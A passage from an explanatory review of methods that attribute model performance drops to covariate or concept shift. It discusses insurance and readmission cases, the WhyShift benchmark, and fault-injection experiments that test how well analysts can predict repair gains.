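The second case is a neural network that predicts whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. Its accuracy was 84% in Nebraska and 66% in Louisiana. Most of the drop came from concept shift, and income was clearly the most important variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may explain this. The rules for public insurance may also explain it, since Louisiana extended Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, to more adults in 2016, while Nebraska did so only in 2020.

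For this case they did test repairs, by revising the model using the highest-ranked variables and comparing the result with a revision based on another method's ranking, for between one and eight variables. The differences in AUC ranged from −0.002 to 0.007, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only three of the eight comparisons. The hierarchical ranking was therefore at most slightly better. The comparison does not show how much of the 18-point drop either revision recovered, which matters more to someone deciding whether the analysis is worth the effort.

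In 2025, Singh and colleagues reported that SHIFT found interpretable subgroups in real data and that the targeted corrections it suggested reduced the performance loss there. These results address the second question directly, but they come from the method's own developers.

A repair for a subgroup also needs a different measure of success. In the earlier example with two age groups, the overall gap was zero although the loss for patients under 60 had risen from 0.05 to 0.09. Bringing that loss back to 0.05 would lower the average loss from 0.094 to 0.070, but a gap of zero can't be divided into shares, so the improvement can't be reported as one. Anyone testing such a repair should report the loss in the subgroup and in everyone else, using records that were not used to find the subgroup.

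### Is concept shift the usual cause?

The readmission and insurance cases gave opposite answers, leaving open which is more typical. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with more than 86,000 model configurations and found that concept shift was the most common kind. Their collection of shifts, WhyShift, appeared at NeurIPS 2023. Hongseok Namkoong worked on both WhyShift and DISDE.

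The finding matters because many benchmarks for robust models focus on covariate shift. Liu and colleagues warn that conclusions about which training methods work best may not hold when P(Y | X) changes. They also looked for the input regions where P(Y | X) had changed most, so that developers could collect new data or add new variables for those regions.

The large number of configurations makes the result less dependent on the choice of model, but the result still comes from only five datasets. Liu and colleagues also selected the shifts, so these are not a random sample of the shifts that occur in deployment. Concept shift here means a change in the outcome's distribution given the recorded inputs. In the West Virginia example, leaving out education was enough to produce such a change, so a finding of concept shift in a table with few columns may reflect missing variables.

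Later work supports part of the claim. The insurance case is consistent with it, and Lyu and colleagues (2025) found signs of concept shift in three medical datasets. The corrected estimates for the eight tabular datasets of Reddy and colleagues (2025) also support it.

These later results do not show that concept shift usually causes most of the gap. Reddy and colleagues measured the size of the shifts, not their effect on a model's loss. In their hospital readmission data, the corrected figure for concept shift (0.078) was smaller than the figure for input shift (0.097). Feng and colleagues' heart failure data provide a clear counterexample, since accuracy fell 17 points mainly because of the shift in inputs. An analyst with tabular data should expect some concept shift but still measure both terms.

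### Testing with injected faults

No one knows the correct attribution for any of these natural shifts. Even when the shares add up to the total change in error, the individual shares could still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues list the true shifts as known for their three synthetic or partly synthetic datasets and unknown for the other two, eICU and Camelyon17.

As a compromise, researchers can inject known faults into real records and run the same model on the original and damaged versions. The difference in performance is the true effect of the fault, whatever else has changed between source and target. In October 2026, Leest and colleagues used this approach with 12 tabular datasets and three time-ordered datasets covering customer churn, taxi trips and loan defaults. The faults they injected included missing values, failed joins, outdated records and changed units.

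They tested how well an analyst can predict the gain from repairing a fault before the target's outcomes are known. Their method reproduces the fault on labelled source data and reweights those data to resemble the target population. For missing values in the 12 datasets, the actual gain in F1 averaged 0.021 in absolute size, and the prediction was off by 0.007 on average. On the churn data, the gain averaged 0.033 and the prediction error 0.016. Without the reweighting, the average error was 0.008 on the 12 datasets and 0.024 on the churn data.

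In an illustration using 12 weeks of churn predictions, Leest and colleagues injected five faults on top of the natural changes. In week 6, a failed join affected many users, but repairing it would have improved the model little. Correcting a wrong table of payment types would have helped most. In week 9, the best repair was to correct a change in currency units. The full method identified this repair, but the method without reweighting predicted that it would make the model slightly worse. In week 12, correcting outdated activity records lowered the F1 score because the loss of recall outweighed the gain in precision.

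The study did not test DISDE or the Shapley method, but a researcher could use the same design to test them. After injecting two faults, the researcher could run the model on the same records with neither fault, each fault alone, and both. The four losses would give the exact Shapley value of each fault without any weights or hybrid distributions, and the researcher could compare a method's estimates with these values. Five faults would require 32 versions of the records, which is still few enough to run. The comparison would test how accurately the method estimates an interaction, but not whether splitting the interaction equally is the right convention.

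Designers of such tests would need to define the right answer carefully, because a fault in the inputs can look like concept shift. Suppose that 10% of users are inactive, and that 40% of inactive users leave but only 10% of active users do. If a failed join records half of the active users as inactive, the share of recorded inactive users who leave falls from 40% to about 15%. The true relation between activity and leaving has not changed, but P(Y | X) has changed in the recorded data, so DISDE would report concept shift. Some of the concept shift that researchers find in tabular data could come from faults like this.

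Experiments with injected faults also leave the natural part of the shift unexplained. In week 8 of the churn illustration, performance fell sharply even without the faults, as the share of users who left nearly doubled from the week before. The method missed this, and Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. Their main experiments also assume that someone has already identified each fault correctly. When they injected four faults at once and left some unidentified, the estimates of repair gains became less accurate but were still better than assuming no gain. They have not yet tried the method on a model in operation, where engineers would have to find the faults first.
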